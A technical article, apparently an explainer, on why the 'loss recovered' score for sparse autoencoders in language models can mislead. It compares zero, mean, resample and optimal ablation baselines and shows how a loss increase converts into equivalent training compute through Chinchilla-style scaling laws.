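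A trained SAE is very unlikely to fail like this. If none of its latents fire, it outputs its decoder bias, which training typically places near the centre of the activations, not at zero. Among the residual-stream SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list, the most damaging one, placed after the last block of Gemma-7B, gave a loss of 8.54 nats. This SAE was very poor, with about 2% of its latents ever active, but its loss was still 3.9 nats below L_zero. The bottom of the scale is therefore a failure that SAE researchers have little reason to worry about, and as Gao and colleagues warn, even very poor reconstructions can score highly against it.

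## Why can a score near 100% hide serious damage?

Two of the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B have the same score, 95.09%. The one after block 20 raises the model's loss by 0.42 nats, while the one after block 28 raises it by 1.27 nats, enough to take perplexity from 7.2 to 25.6. The scores match because zeroing the stream also raises the loss about three times as much after block 28 as after block 20.

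In the residual stream, the score's denominator is usually so large that a serious increase in loss lowers the score by only a few percentage points. The score also weights every nat equally, although a model has to learn far more to reduce its loss by the last half-nat than by the first.

### How much loss a percentage point covers

Rearranging the formula gives the damage behind any score:

loss increase = (1 − loss recovered) × (L_zero − L_clean)

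The table below shows the loss increases this gives for the Gemma-2-2B site described earlier, where the denominator is 9.5 nats. The right-hand column gives the factor by which perplexity rises.

| Loss recovered | Loss increase (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| 98% | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 0.475 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.59 |

For example, suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, the SAE raises it to 3, and zeroing the stream raises it to 13. The score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%, because the SAE adds one-eleventh as much loss as zeroing the stream does. But the SAE still raises the model's perplexity from 7.4 to 20.1, so the score doesn't mean that the SAE preserves nine-tenths of the model.

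Because L_zero varies so much with depth, the score can even rank the more damaging of two SAEs higher. In Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE after block 6 with 4.3 active latents per token scores 97.8% and raises the loss by 0.30 nats. One after block 13 with 5.4 active latents scores 98.3% but raises the loss by 0.47 nats.

The discrepancy is larger between different kinds of site. One SAE on the MLP output of block 13 scores only 33% but raises the loss by just 0.03 nats, about a sixteenth of the increase caused by the 98.3% SAE in the residual stream after the same block. The 33% is correct, because this SAE loses two-thirds of the benefit the MLP output provides, but that benefit is tiny.

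### Scores for predictors that know very little

We can also judge a percentage by comparing it with what an obviously inadequate predictor would score. The table below scores three such predictors against Gemma-7B by replacing L_SAE with each predictor's loss, using the L_zero that Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured after four of the model's blocks.

- A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a loss of exactly ln V, or 12.45 nats.
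- A table of token frequencies is assumed to have a loss of 8.5 nats, the estimate from Zipf's law given earlier.
- The weaker language model is hypothetical, with a loss one nat above Gemma-7B's.

| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Block 6 | Block 13 | Block 20 | Block 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 12.45 | 27% | 64% | 42% | 0% |
| Token frequencies (assumed) | 8.5 | 56% | 79% | 65% | 40% |
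| Weaker model (assumed) | 3.54 | 93% | 96% | 94% | 90% |

A uniform guess uses no information about the text, not even its language, yet it would recover 64% of the loss at block 13. The zeroed model there assigns high probability to wrong tokens, so its loss is much higher than that of a uniform guess. The uniform guess gets the expected 0% only after block 27, where L_zero equals ln V.

At that block, the frequency table scores 40%, and the most damaging SAE, with a loss of 8.54 nats, scores 39%. If the Zipf estimate is about right, the model with this SAE spliced in predicts no better than one that ignores context.

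The weaker model gets at least 90% everywhere, despite a perplexity of 34.6 against Gemma-7B's 12.7.

Partly trained models allow a similar test with measured losses. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists the loss of Pythia models at successive points in training, along with their accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Random guessing scores 50%. For the scores below, Pythia-160M after 2,000 training steps serves as the original model, its earlier versions serve as the damaged ones, and L_zero is assumed to be 10.8 nats, the loss of a uniform guess.

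| Training steps | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.47 | 5% | 50% |
| 64 | 9.32 | 24% | 44% |
| 128 | 8.19 | 43% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 5.43 | 88% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 4.71 | 100% | 72% |

After 128 steps, the model does no better than chance on grammar but recovers 43% of the loss, measured against the same model after 2,000 steps. After 1,000 steps it recovers 88%, but its advantage over guessing on BLiMP, a grammar test, is only about two-thirds of the 2,000-step model's. The 2,000-step model is also a low standard, since its training had barely begun. In the smaller Pythia-70M, the loss was 4.73 nats after 4,000 steps and 4.60 after 8,000. By the same calculation, the 4,000-step model scores 98% against the 8,000-step model.

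A smaller model from the same family would also score well. Pythia-410M has about a seventh as many parameters as Pythia-2.8B. If its loss on the same text is 0.3 nats higher (an assumed figure, but probably close), it would score 96.5% against the L_zero measured after block 12 of the larger model. The sparsest Gated SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list at that site raises the loss by 0.35 nats and scores 95.9%. On that assumption, splicing in the SAE raises the loss slightly more than replacing the whole model with Pythia-410M.

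Leo Gao, lead author on the TopK work, suggested on the Alignment Forum that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this metric while explaining only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do.

Gao's 90% is hard to check exactly, because the two models divide text into different tokens and their losses per token aren't directly comparable. If we assume that, on the same text and tokens, the smallest GPT-2 has a loss of 3.3 nats and GPT-4 has a loss between 1.5 and 2.0, then GPT-2 scores between 81% and 85% with a uniform guess as the baseline. With an L_zero of 15 nats, it scores between 87% and 90%. Zero ablation gave losses above 15 nats at four of the nine residual-stream sites measured in Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Gao's 90% is therefore a little high for the uniform baseline and about right for one with a higher loss, but even 81% is surprisingly high for a model so much weaker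 than GPT-4.

### A nat is worth more in a better model

The other problem is that the score is linear in the loss, which a better choice of L_zero would not change. If the denominator is the same, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats lowers the score by as many percentage points as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. This is fair in terms of probability, because both rises divide the probability the model gives the correct token by about 1.65. But the model that started at 1.5 nats has probably lost much more of its capability.

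A language model needs far fewer tokens to reduce its loss by one nat early in training than later. Between steps 16 and 32, Pythia-160M's loss fell by 0.48 nats while it trained on 34 million tokens. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, its loss fell by 0.73 nats over 2.1 billion tokens, which is about 40 times as many tokens per nat, and the model was still at an early stage. Between steps 4,000 and 8,000, Pythia-70M's loss fell by only 0.13 nats over 8.4 billion tokens, though a smaller model also has less room to improve.

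Much of what a model learns first is also simple. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) looked for a single direction inside language models that encodes how common each token is. In the Pythia models this direction was absent before training and well formed within a few thousand steps, which fits earlier evidence that young models predict largely from token frequencies. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models became better at predicting this text early in training and then worse, as they came to rely on more complicated patterns. (Later they improved again, by picking up the statistics of the artificial text from the context.)

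BLiMP accuracy, a measure of grammar, shows the same pattern. Pythia-160M's loss fell by nearly 3 nats, from 11.04 to 8.19, with no measurable gain in accuracy. Accuracy then rose from 51% to 65% as the loss fell by about 3 more nats, to 5.43.

None of these checkpoints gets below 4.6 nats, so they can't directly show what happens between 1.5 and 2.0, but there is good reason to expect the same pattern. Text is never fully predictable, so no model can reach zero loss. If the lowest achievable loss were 1.2 nats (again an assumed figure), a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 would increase the avoidable loss from 0.3 to 0.8 nats, nearly tripling it. A rise from 4.5 to 5.0 would increase it from 3.3 to 3.8 nats, or 15%.

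Averaging over tokens also hides damage, because much of a strong model's knowledge matters only occasionally. Suppose a model has 1,000 pieces of specialised knowledge, each needed on one token in 10,000 and lowering the loss on that token by 3 nats. An SAE that lost all 1,000 would raise the average loss by 0.3 nats. With a denominator of 9.5 nats, it would score 97%, and the model would still predict commas and common words as well as before. This is how Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 SAE could score 98.2% and still leave the model with the loss of one trained on about a tenth of the compute.

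Equal scores therefore do not mean equal fidelity in a weak model and a strong one. The denominator adds to the problem because a stronger model has a lower L_clean, which widens the gap between L_clean and L_zero. If L_zero is 10.8 nats, a score of 95% allows a loss increase of 0.32 nats when L_clean is 4.5, and 0.47 nats when L_clean is 1.5. An SAE for the stronger model can thus increase the loss more and get the same score, even though the lost nats are harder to recover.

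Vocabulary size matters as well. Gemma's vocabulary is about five times the size of Pythia's, which raises the loss of a uniform guess by 1.6 nats, whatever the quality of the SAE. (Changing the tokens changes L_clean too, so the net effect on the score is harder to predict.)

The linear scale is a good measure of how well the spliced model predicts text, but it misleads readers who take the percentage as an amount of capability or as the share of the model's internal workings that the SAE has captured. The plain loss increase can be misread in the same way, though it doesn't look like a share of anything.

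### How far the ranking defence goes

The Gated SAE paper used this score with zero ablation as the baseline. In the forum thread, Gao asked whether there was any particular reason for that, since zero ablation completely destroyed the loss in his own experiments. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, called the metric "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially in the residual stream. But he thought the choice of baseline didn't matter for the paper, which compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones, because changing it only rescales the results.

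Changing the baseline doesn't change the ranking of SAEs at any one site. It also preserves the ratios between their shortfalls from 100%, though not the ratios between the scores themselves. After block 13 of Gemma-7B, an ordinary SAE with 29.5 active latents scores 98.7%, and a Gated SAE with 31.8 scores 99.6%. The shortfalls are 1.29 and 0.38 points, a ratio of 3.4, and the loss increases of 0.36 and 0.11 nats have the same ratio. The scores differ by less than one point, so they understate how much the Gated SAE improves on the ordinary one.

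Arthur Conmy, another co-author, agreed that zero ablation was not a great baseline but gave two reasons for using it. It kept the results continuous with Anthropic's earlier work, and it was a little easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires specifying the data used to compute the mean. He added that the revised paper would include all the loss figures so that anyone could rescale them. Another reader, in the copy of the thread on LessWrong where Rajamanoharan and colleagues also took questions, had found the reported scores hard to interpret or compare with other work.

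The revised paper does report L_clean, L_SAE and L_zero for the SAEs it lists, so readers can see that two SAEs with identical scores differ threefold in the damage they do. These losses also make Conmy's rescaling easy. If 0% is set at the 8.5 nats assumed for the frequency table at every depth of Gemma-7B, the score of the Gated SAE after block 6 falls from 97.8% to 95.0%, and the score of the one after block 13 falls from 98.3% to 92.1%. Any other single baseline for the whole model would also rank the two by the damage they do.

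Nanda's argument does not extend to comparisons between layers, because each layer has its own L_zero. A researcher who accepts every SAE above 95%, or who averages scores over layers, therefore applies a different standard at each layer. In Pythia-2.8B, a loss increase of 0.1 nats lowers an SAE's score by 1.2 points after block 20 and by 0.4 points after block 28. Differences in L_clean and vocabulary also affect comparisons between models, and differences in test text, context length and the treatment of special tokens affect comparisons between papers. Raw losses let a reader undo the effect of the denominator, but a loss increase of half a nat still does not mean the same thing in a weak model as in a strong one.

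Continuity with earlier work is also a weaker reason to keep using this score than it seems, because the denominator, the increase in loss from zero ablation, means something different for the residual stream than for a single MLP. Someone comparing Bricken and colleagues' 79% with residual-stream scores in the high nineties would conclude that SAEs had become far more faithful, but much of the difference could come from the denominator.

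## Would mean, resample or optimal ablation be a fairer baseline?

Mean and optimal ablation would be fairer baselines than zero ablation in the residual stream, but they would lower the scores only slightly. The Gemma-2-2B SAE that scores 98.8% against zero ablation would score about 97.6% against a more sensible baseline. With either ablation, the later blocks receive nothing that depends on the text, so the model can do little better than predict each token by its overall frequency. Its loss is still several nats higher than the original model's, which keeps the denominator of loss recovered large.

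The zero baseline is also still used. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, computes its scores by zeroing the residual stream, two years after Gao and colleagues objected to the practice.

### Mean ablation

To mean-ablate a site, an evaluator runs the model on a dataset, averages the activation vectors at that site, and replaces every vector there with the average during the test. The resulting loss, L_mean, takes the place of L_zero in the formula. Mean ablation removes the variation between tokens but keeps what all the activations have in common, including any constant that later layers rely on.

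The mean is a natural zero point because an SAE whose latents never fire outputs roughly the mean, and so would score about 0%. Lieberum and colleagues already use this zero point for squared error, dividing an SAE's error by the error from always predicting the dataset mean.

The information that mean ablation removes depends on the dataset the evaluator chooses. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that it deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt follows the same sentence template, the average vector still carries what the template implies about grammar and the kind of word that comes next. SAE evaluations mostly use broad web text, so the average retains less of this kind of information, but an average over prose would still be an odd baseline for a test on code.

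The evaluator must also choose between one mean pooled over all positions and a separate mean for each position. This matters most for the start-of-sequence marker, whose vector is the same in every text because the first position can attend only to itself. A per-position mean therefore leaves that vector unchanged, while a pooled mean replaces it. The marker's vector can also distort the pooled mean. If it is 100 times as long as an ordinary vector and the passages are 128 tokens long, it adds a component about 0.8 times the length of an ordinary vector. The evaluator can avoid this distortion by leaving the marker out of the average. Per-position means need more data because each passage supplies only one vector per position.

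Mean ablation also assumes that the later layers can handle the average vector, which may be unlike anything they normally receive. Suppose a model represented the days of the week as seven points around a circle. Their mean would be the centre, which represents no day, and nothing in training would have made the later layers treat it as an unspecified day. L_mean could therefore still include loss caused by an unfamiliar input.

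Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use mean ablation to test what an SAE leaves out. They worked with GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They replaced each activation a with

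mean(a) + (a − â)

where â is the SAE's reconstruction. The model then receives only the mean and the part of the activation that the SAE missed. If the SAE had captured everything the task needs, this would do as much damage as mean ablation, so they report the damage relative to that. The test has a more meaningful reference point than zeros would give it, since their mean, taken over IOI prompts, still contains what all such prompts share.

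### Resample ablation and causal scrubbing

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one the model computed at the same site on another, randomly chosen input, so each substitute is a vector the model really produces. For example, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes an experiment on the induction heads of a two-layer, attention-only model. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The experiment replaced their outputs with outputs computed on random other sequences to see how much the model's performance suffered.

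Resample ablation comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which tests explanations of how a model does something. An explanation specifies which parts of the model matter and which property of the input each part depends on. The test then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies this is harmless. For example, if a part supposedly depends only on whether the input is a question, then its activation on one question can be replaced with its activation on any other. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from random inputs. If the explanation is correct, these swaps should barely change the loss.

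Causal scrubbing has its own loss-recovered ratio:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_clean)

L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so each prediction is scored against the answer to a different input.

This baseline has a similar flaw to zero ablation. In one experiment, Redwood tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Its loss was 0.0003 normally and 4.30 with shuffled answers. Scrubbing the model according to one explanation gave a loss of 1.22, for a score of 72%. But 26% of the strings were balanced, and a classifier that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed model did worse than this constant guess and still scored 72%, because the shuffled answers are confident and often wrong,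 which makes L_random very high. One of the method's authors later wrote of its scores in general, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The 72% may still be evidence that the explanation captured something, since the scrubbed model is also overconfident.

The same problem arises when an evaluator resamples the residual stream at every position from a single other passage. The later blocks then compute what they would have computed for that passage, so the model predicts the wrong text. The loss is the same as if the evaluator had shuffled the model's final predictions between passages. An advantage is that this baseline is the same at every depth, whereas L_zero ranges from 12.45 to 30.36 nats in Gemma-7B. This no longer holds if each position gets its vector from a different passage, because later attention layers then mix vectors from unrelated passages in a way that depends on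 depth.

But resampling is a harsh baseline for a good model. Suppose a language has two equally common tokens, and a model always gives one of them a 99% chance of coming next and is right 99% of the time. Its loss is 0.06 nats. If its predictions are taken from another passage, they are wrong about half the time, and the loss rises to 2.31 nats. Guessing 50/50 would give a loss of only 0.69 nats. Resampling the stream therefore measures the effect of predicting from the wrong context, which raises the loss more than having no context does.

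### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing misleads the later layers, either by making them respond as if the input were a different one or by giving them a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A resampled residual stream is a clear case of spoofing, and so is the zeroed stream that leads Pythia to a confident, wrong prediction. Li and Janson argue that a measure of a component's importance should count only deletion.

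They therefore replace the activation with whichever constant vector does the least damage:

a* = the vector a that minimises the average loss of the model with the activation set to a

They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input, including zero, mean and resample ablation, can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution, so its expected loss is the average of those constants' losses, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Li and Janson measure loss against the original model's predictions, but the same argument works for loss on the true next token.

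There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same with batches of 20 examples for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if validation loss doesn't improve for 150 steps. Each site therefore needs a small training run. The result depends on the dataset, as the mean does, and gradient descent may miss the best vector.

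Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with the one from a nearly identical prompt with different names, and so removes little besides the names. They think this is probably the best of the earlier methods when suitable prompts exist.

| Ablation method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
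|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, although both removed all of the component's information about the input. Li and Janson attribute the entire excess to spoofing. Mean ablation did three times as much damage as optimal ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so rescaling its results would not fix the problem.

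Counterfactual ablation is of little use for scoring SAEs, because ordinary web text doesn't come in matched pairs. Li and Janson similarly point out that suitable pairs may be hard or impossible to construct for general model behaviours.

Li and Janson's experiments cover heads, MLPs, the connections between components and the embeddings of a few tokens, but not a whole residual stream, and the 11.1% figure can't carry over to one. Zeroing the stream of Gemma-2-2B after block 12 raises the loss by 9.50 nats. If the best constant did 11.1% as much damage, it would raise the loss by 1.05 nats, to about 4.0. A constant stream couldn't get the loss that low, because it gives the later blocks no information about the text, whereas the rest of the model can still process the text when a single head loses its output.

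Replacing the residual stream with a constant limits the model in the same way as replacing it with zeros. A model with rotary position embeddings then makes the same prediction at every position, so its loss is lowest when that prediction matches the overall token frequencies. Using a separate constant for each position could help only as much as position alone helps predict the next token, which is very little in long passages.

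No constant is guaranteed to reach that limit at every depth, but the limit on the best constant cannot rise at later blocks, because a constant stream at one block becomes a constant stream at the next. An optimal baseline should therefore be much steadier across depth than L_zero.

### What circuit research found about the choice

Most of the evidence on how ablation affects fidelity scores comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers think performs a particular task. To test this, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

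The best-known circuit is one for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers used mean ablation and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes:

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially. When they did this only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
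- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at every position lowered the score.
- Computing the mean from more prompts raised it steadily.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues say that such results would have made the circuit's discoverers much less confident in it and might have led them to a different circuit.

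Li and Janson found similarly large effects when they searched for the best IOI circuits under each method. With 1,000 connections, circuits tested with optimal ablation showed 62% less damage than those tested with mean ablation and 88% less than those tested with resample ablation. The hand-found circuit also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size showed only 29% less damage. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits showed 84–85% less damage than the hand-found one.

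The baseline can also change which layers seem to matter. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they hid the subject with random noise, restoring layers recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer. When they used an optimal constant instead, the peak was 42.6%, at layers 30–34. In the middle of the network, however, restoring layers recovered less on average with the constant (1.7%) than with noise (7.0%).

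The differences between these baselines partly reflect what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only position information, which is the same for every input, so resampling that connection changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the model. Three circuit-finding methods all perfectly recovered the circuit that resample ablation requires, but none recovered the full circuit that zero ablation requires.

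An SAE evaluator must also decide whether supplying a constant should count as fidelity. The SAE on the MLP output of Gemma-7B's block 6 produced only its bias on most tokens, but it scored 42% because zero ablation had removed the constant that the bias supplied. Against mean ablation it would presumably score much closer to 0%.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which builds circuits out of SAE latents, also uses mean ablation, according to Li and Janson. With this baseline, a circuit's score is 0% when every latent is fixed at its mean and 100% for the full model, so the score has the same form as loss recovered.

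SAE scores depend less on the choice of ablation than circuit scores do. In a circuit test, the ablated values feed into the components under test, so changing the ablation changes the experiment. When an evaluator splices in an SAE at one site, L_SAE involves no ablation, so the choice of baseline only determines which loss counts as 0% recovered.

### One SAE under several baselines

The SAE after block 12 of Gemma-2-2B raises the loss by 0.11 nats, from a clean loss of 2.94. The table gives its loss-recovered score with the 0% point set at four different losses.

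| Baseline | Loss at 0% (nats) | Denominator (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation (measured) | 12.44 | 9.50 | 98.8% |
| Token frequencies (Zipf estimate) | 8.5 | 5.56 | 98.0% |
| Mean ablation (assumed) | 7.5 | 4.56 | 97.6% |
| Current token only (assumed) | 5.5 | 2.56 | 95.7% |

The 7.5 nats for mean ablation is an assumption. Lieberum and colleagues report that mean-ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer, but they don't say by how much. I chose a figure one nat below the Zipf estimate, which is probably too high for English text. If predicting from token frequencies gives a loss of about 7.5 nats, that is also roughly the lowest loss any constant vector could reach, and the actual mean vector may give a higher one. A score of 97.6% would then be close to the minimum for this SAE under any baseline that ignores the text.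 Resample ablation would give a higher score, because confident predictions for the wrong text have a higher loss than predictions from token frequencies.

Moving 0% to 7.5 nats removes the strangest results. In Gemma-7B, a uniform guess over the vocabulary could score 64% against zero ablation, but would score about −100% against this baseline. The most damaging SAE after that model's last block would fall from 39% to −21%. A negative score is correct here, because a table of token frequencies would predict tokens better than the model does with that SAE inserted.

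At the output of a single layer, a better baseline can make the ratio less useful. Zeroing the MLP output of Gemma-7B's block 13 raises the loss by only 0.045 nats. If optimal ablation raised it by 11.1% as much, the denominator would be 0.005 nats, and the score of the SAE that raises the loss by 0.03 nats would fall from 33% to about −500%. In the last block's attention layer, an SAE that output a constant gave a lower loss than the original activations did. With that constant as the baseline, the denominator would be negative and the score meaningless. The loss increase in nats is easier to interpret at such sites.

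In the residual stream the denominator is still large. If 0% is set at a loss of 7.5 nats, an SAE that raised Gemma-2-2B's loss by half a nat, and therefore its perplexity by 65%, would score 89%. The scale is also still linear, so an SAE that raised the loss by a full nat would score 78%.

A stricter baseline would have to keep some information about the text. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical model that predicts from only the current token at each position. An evaluator could approximate this by replacing each vector with the average for its token, but the score would still fall only to 95.7%. Lowering it to 90% would require setting 0% at a loss of 4.04 nats, which is the loss of a model that already predicts text fairly well.

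## How is a loss increase converted into lost training compute?

Researchers estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE spliced in. That amount, as a fraction of the original model's training compute, is the SAE's equivalent compute. If it is 10%, the SAE has a tenfold compute overhead. This measure needs no ablated baseline and, unlike loss recovered, penalizes the same loss increase more in a strong model than in a weak one. By one published estimate of how loss depends on compute, an SAE that recovers 99% of the loss can have an equivalent compute of only 7%.

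### The GPT-4 result

Gao and colleagues proposed the measure because they found raw losses hard to interpret and distrusted scores based on zero ablation. Their main example is a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It reconstructs the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They chose that depth because it should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They used contexts of 64 tokens.

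With this SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.) The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, which Gao and colleagues report in a footnote "for completeness".

Gao and colleagues don't explain in the body of the paper how they arrived at the 10%, but they had suitable models for a direct comparison. They also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and they plot these models on a scale that runs from a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to all of it. If they took the 10% from the measured losses of this series, it is more reliable than an estimate based on constants from unrelated models.

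The 10% applies only to passages of 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The figure therefore leaves out any damage the SAE does to abilities that need a longer context. The overhead could also be higher for stronger models. At a fixed number of active latents, SAEs for larger models in the series needed more latents to reach the same squared error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

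### Deriving the conversion

Without a series of smaller models, a researcher can use a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trained on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

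L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. For a given budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best split between the two follows in four steps, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through in more detail:

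1. Replace D with C/(6N). For a fixed C, the loss now depends only on N.
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point at which shifting compute between parameters and data no longer lowers the loss.
3. Solve for N and D. The best N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Put these back into the equation. A/N^α and B/D^β both shrink in proportion to C^(−g), where g = αβ/(α+β).

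The lowest loss a budget can buy is therefore

L(C) = E + K·C^(−g)

where K combines the other constants. The exponent g sets how fast the avoidable loss, L − E, falls as compute grows. If g is 0.155, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the avoidable loss.

Now suppose the original model used compute C and reached L_clean, while a weaker model used C′ and reached L_SAE. Dividing one avoidable loss by the other cancels K:

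(L_clean − E) / (L_SAE − E) = (C′/C)^g

Raising both sides to the power 1/g gives the conversion:

equivalent compute = C′/C = ((L_clean − E) / (L_SAE − E))^(1/g)

The ratio is raised to the power 1/g, which is about 6, so small changes in the ratio have a large effect on the result. If an SAE increases the avoidable loss by half, the ratio is 2/3, and (2/3)^6 is about 0.09.

### A worked example

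Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 nats and an SAE raises it by 0.11, as the Gemma-2-2B SAE does. The calculation needs values for E and g, and there are two competing sets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) lists the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained, to more decimal places than the original paper, and those from its own refit of the same equation.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
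|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α and β | 0.339 and 0.285 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| g = αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Avoidable loss before splicing | 0.307 | 0.183 |
| Avoidable loss after splicing | 0.417 | 0.293 |
| Ratio | 0.736 | 0.624 |
| Equivalent compute | 14% | 7% |
| Compute overhead | 7-fold | 14-fold |

The loss-recovered score doesn't depend on E or g, so it is the same in both columns. The score is 98.9% if zeroing the stream gives a loss of 12.45 nats, which is the loss of a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary.

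The refit is probably the better guide. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Those constants also imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit implies a ratio close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model. Hoffmann's group later confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early. According to the refit, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97 nats, so the model in this example is slightly weaker.

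The next table repeats the calculation for other loss increases, still starting from 2.00 nats.

| Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute (Hoffmann) | Equivalent compute (Besiroglu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 81% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 38% | 26% |
| 0.11 | 98.9% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 0.19% | 0.06% |

To keep half of the compute, an SAE could raise the loss by only about 0.02 to 0.035 nats, so the loss has to be measured precisely. A single bfloat16 rounding step, about 0.016 nats here, would look like losing 28% to 38% of the compute.

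Modest reductions in the loss increase also raise the equivalent compute substantially. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduced the loss increase from SAEs by 30% to 55% by fine-tuning the model around them. A 55% reduction would lower an increase of 0.11 nats to 0.05 and, on the refit, raise the equivalent compute from 7% to 26%.

The two figures for the GPT-4 SAE are also compatible under these laws. If zeroing the stream raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats (an assumed figure), a score of 98.2% would mean a loss increase of 0.18 nats. That increase would match a cut to 10% of the training compute if the model's original loss was about 0.35 to 0.42 nats above the irreducible loss. A gap of that size seems reasonable for a strong model reading short passages.

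### Using the model's own training curve

A researcher who has saved the model's losses during training does not need a scaling law. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) finds the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the simplified version of it. The paper calls the fraction of training completed by that point "pretraining compute recovered".

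Their method decomposes a model's weights, whereas an SAE decomposes its activations. They split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 very simple matrices, about 10,000 of which did anything after training. A second network estimates which of these matrices the model needs at each token position, about 205 on average. Ideally, removing the others leaves the model's output unchanged.

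| Pieces of the weights in use | CE loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

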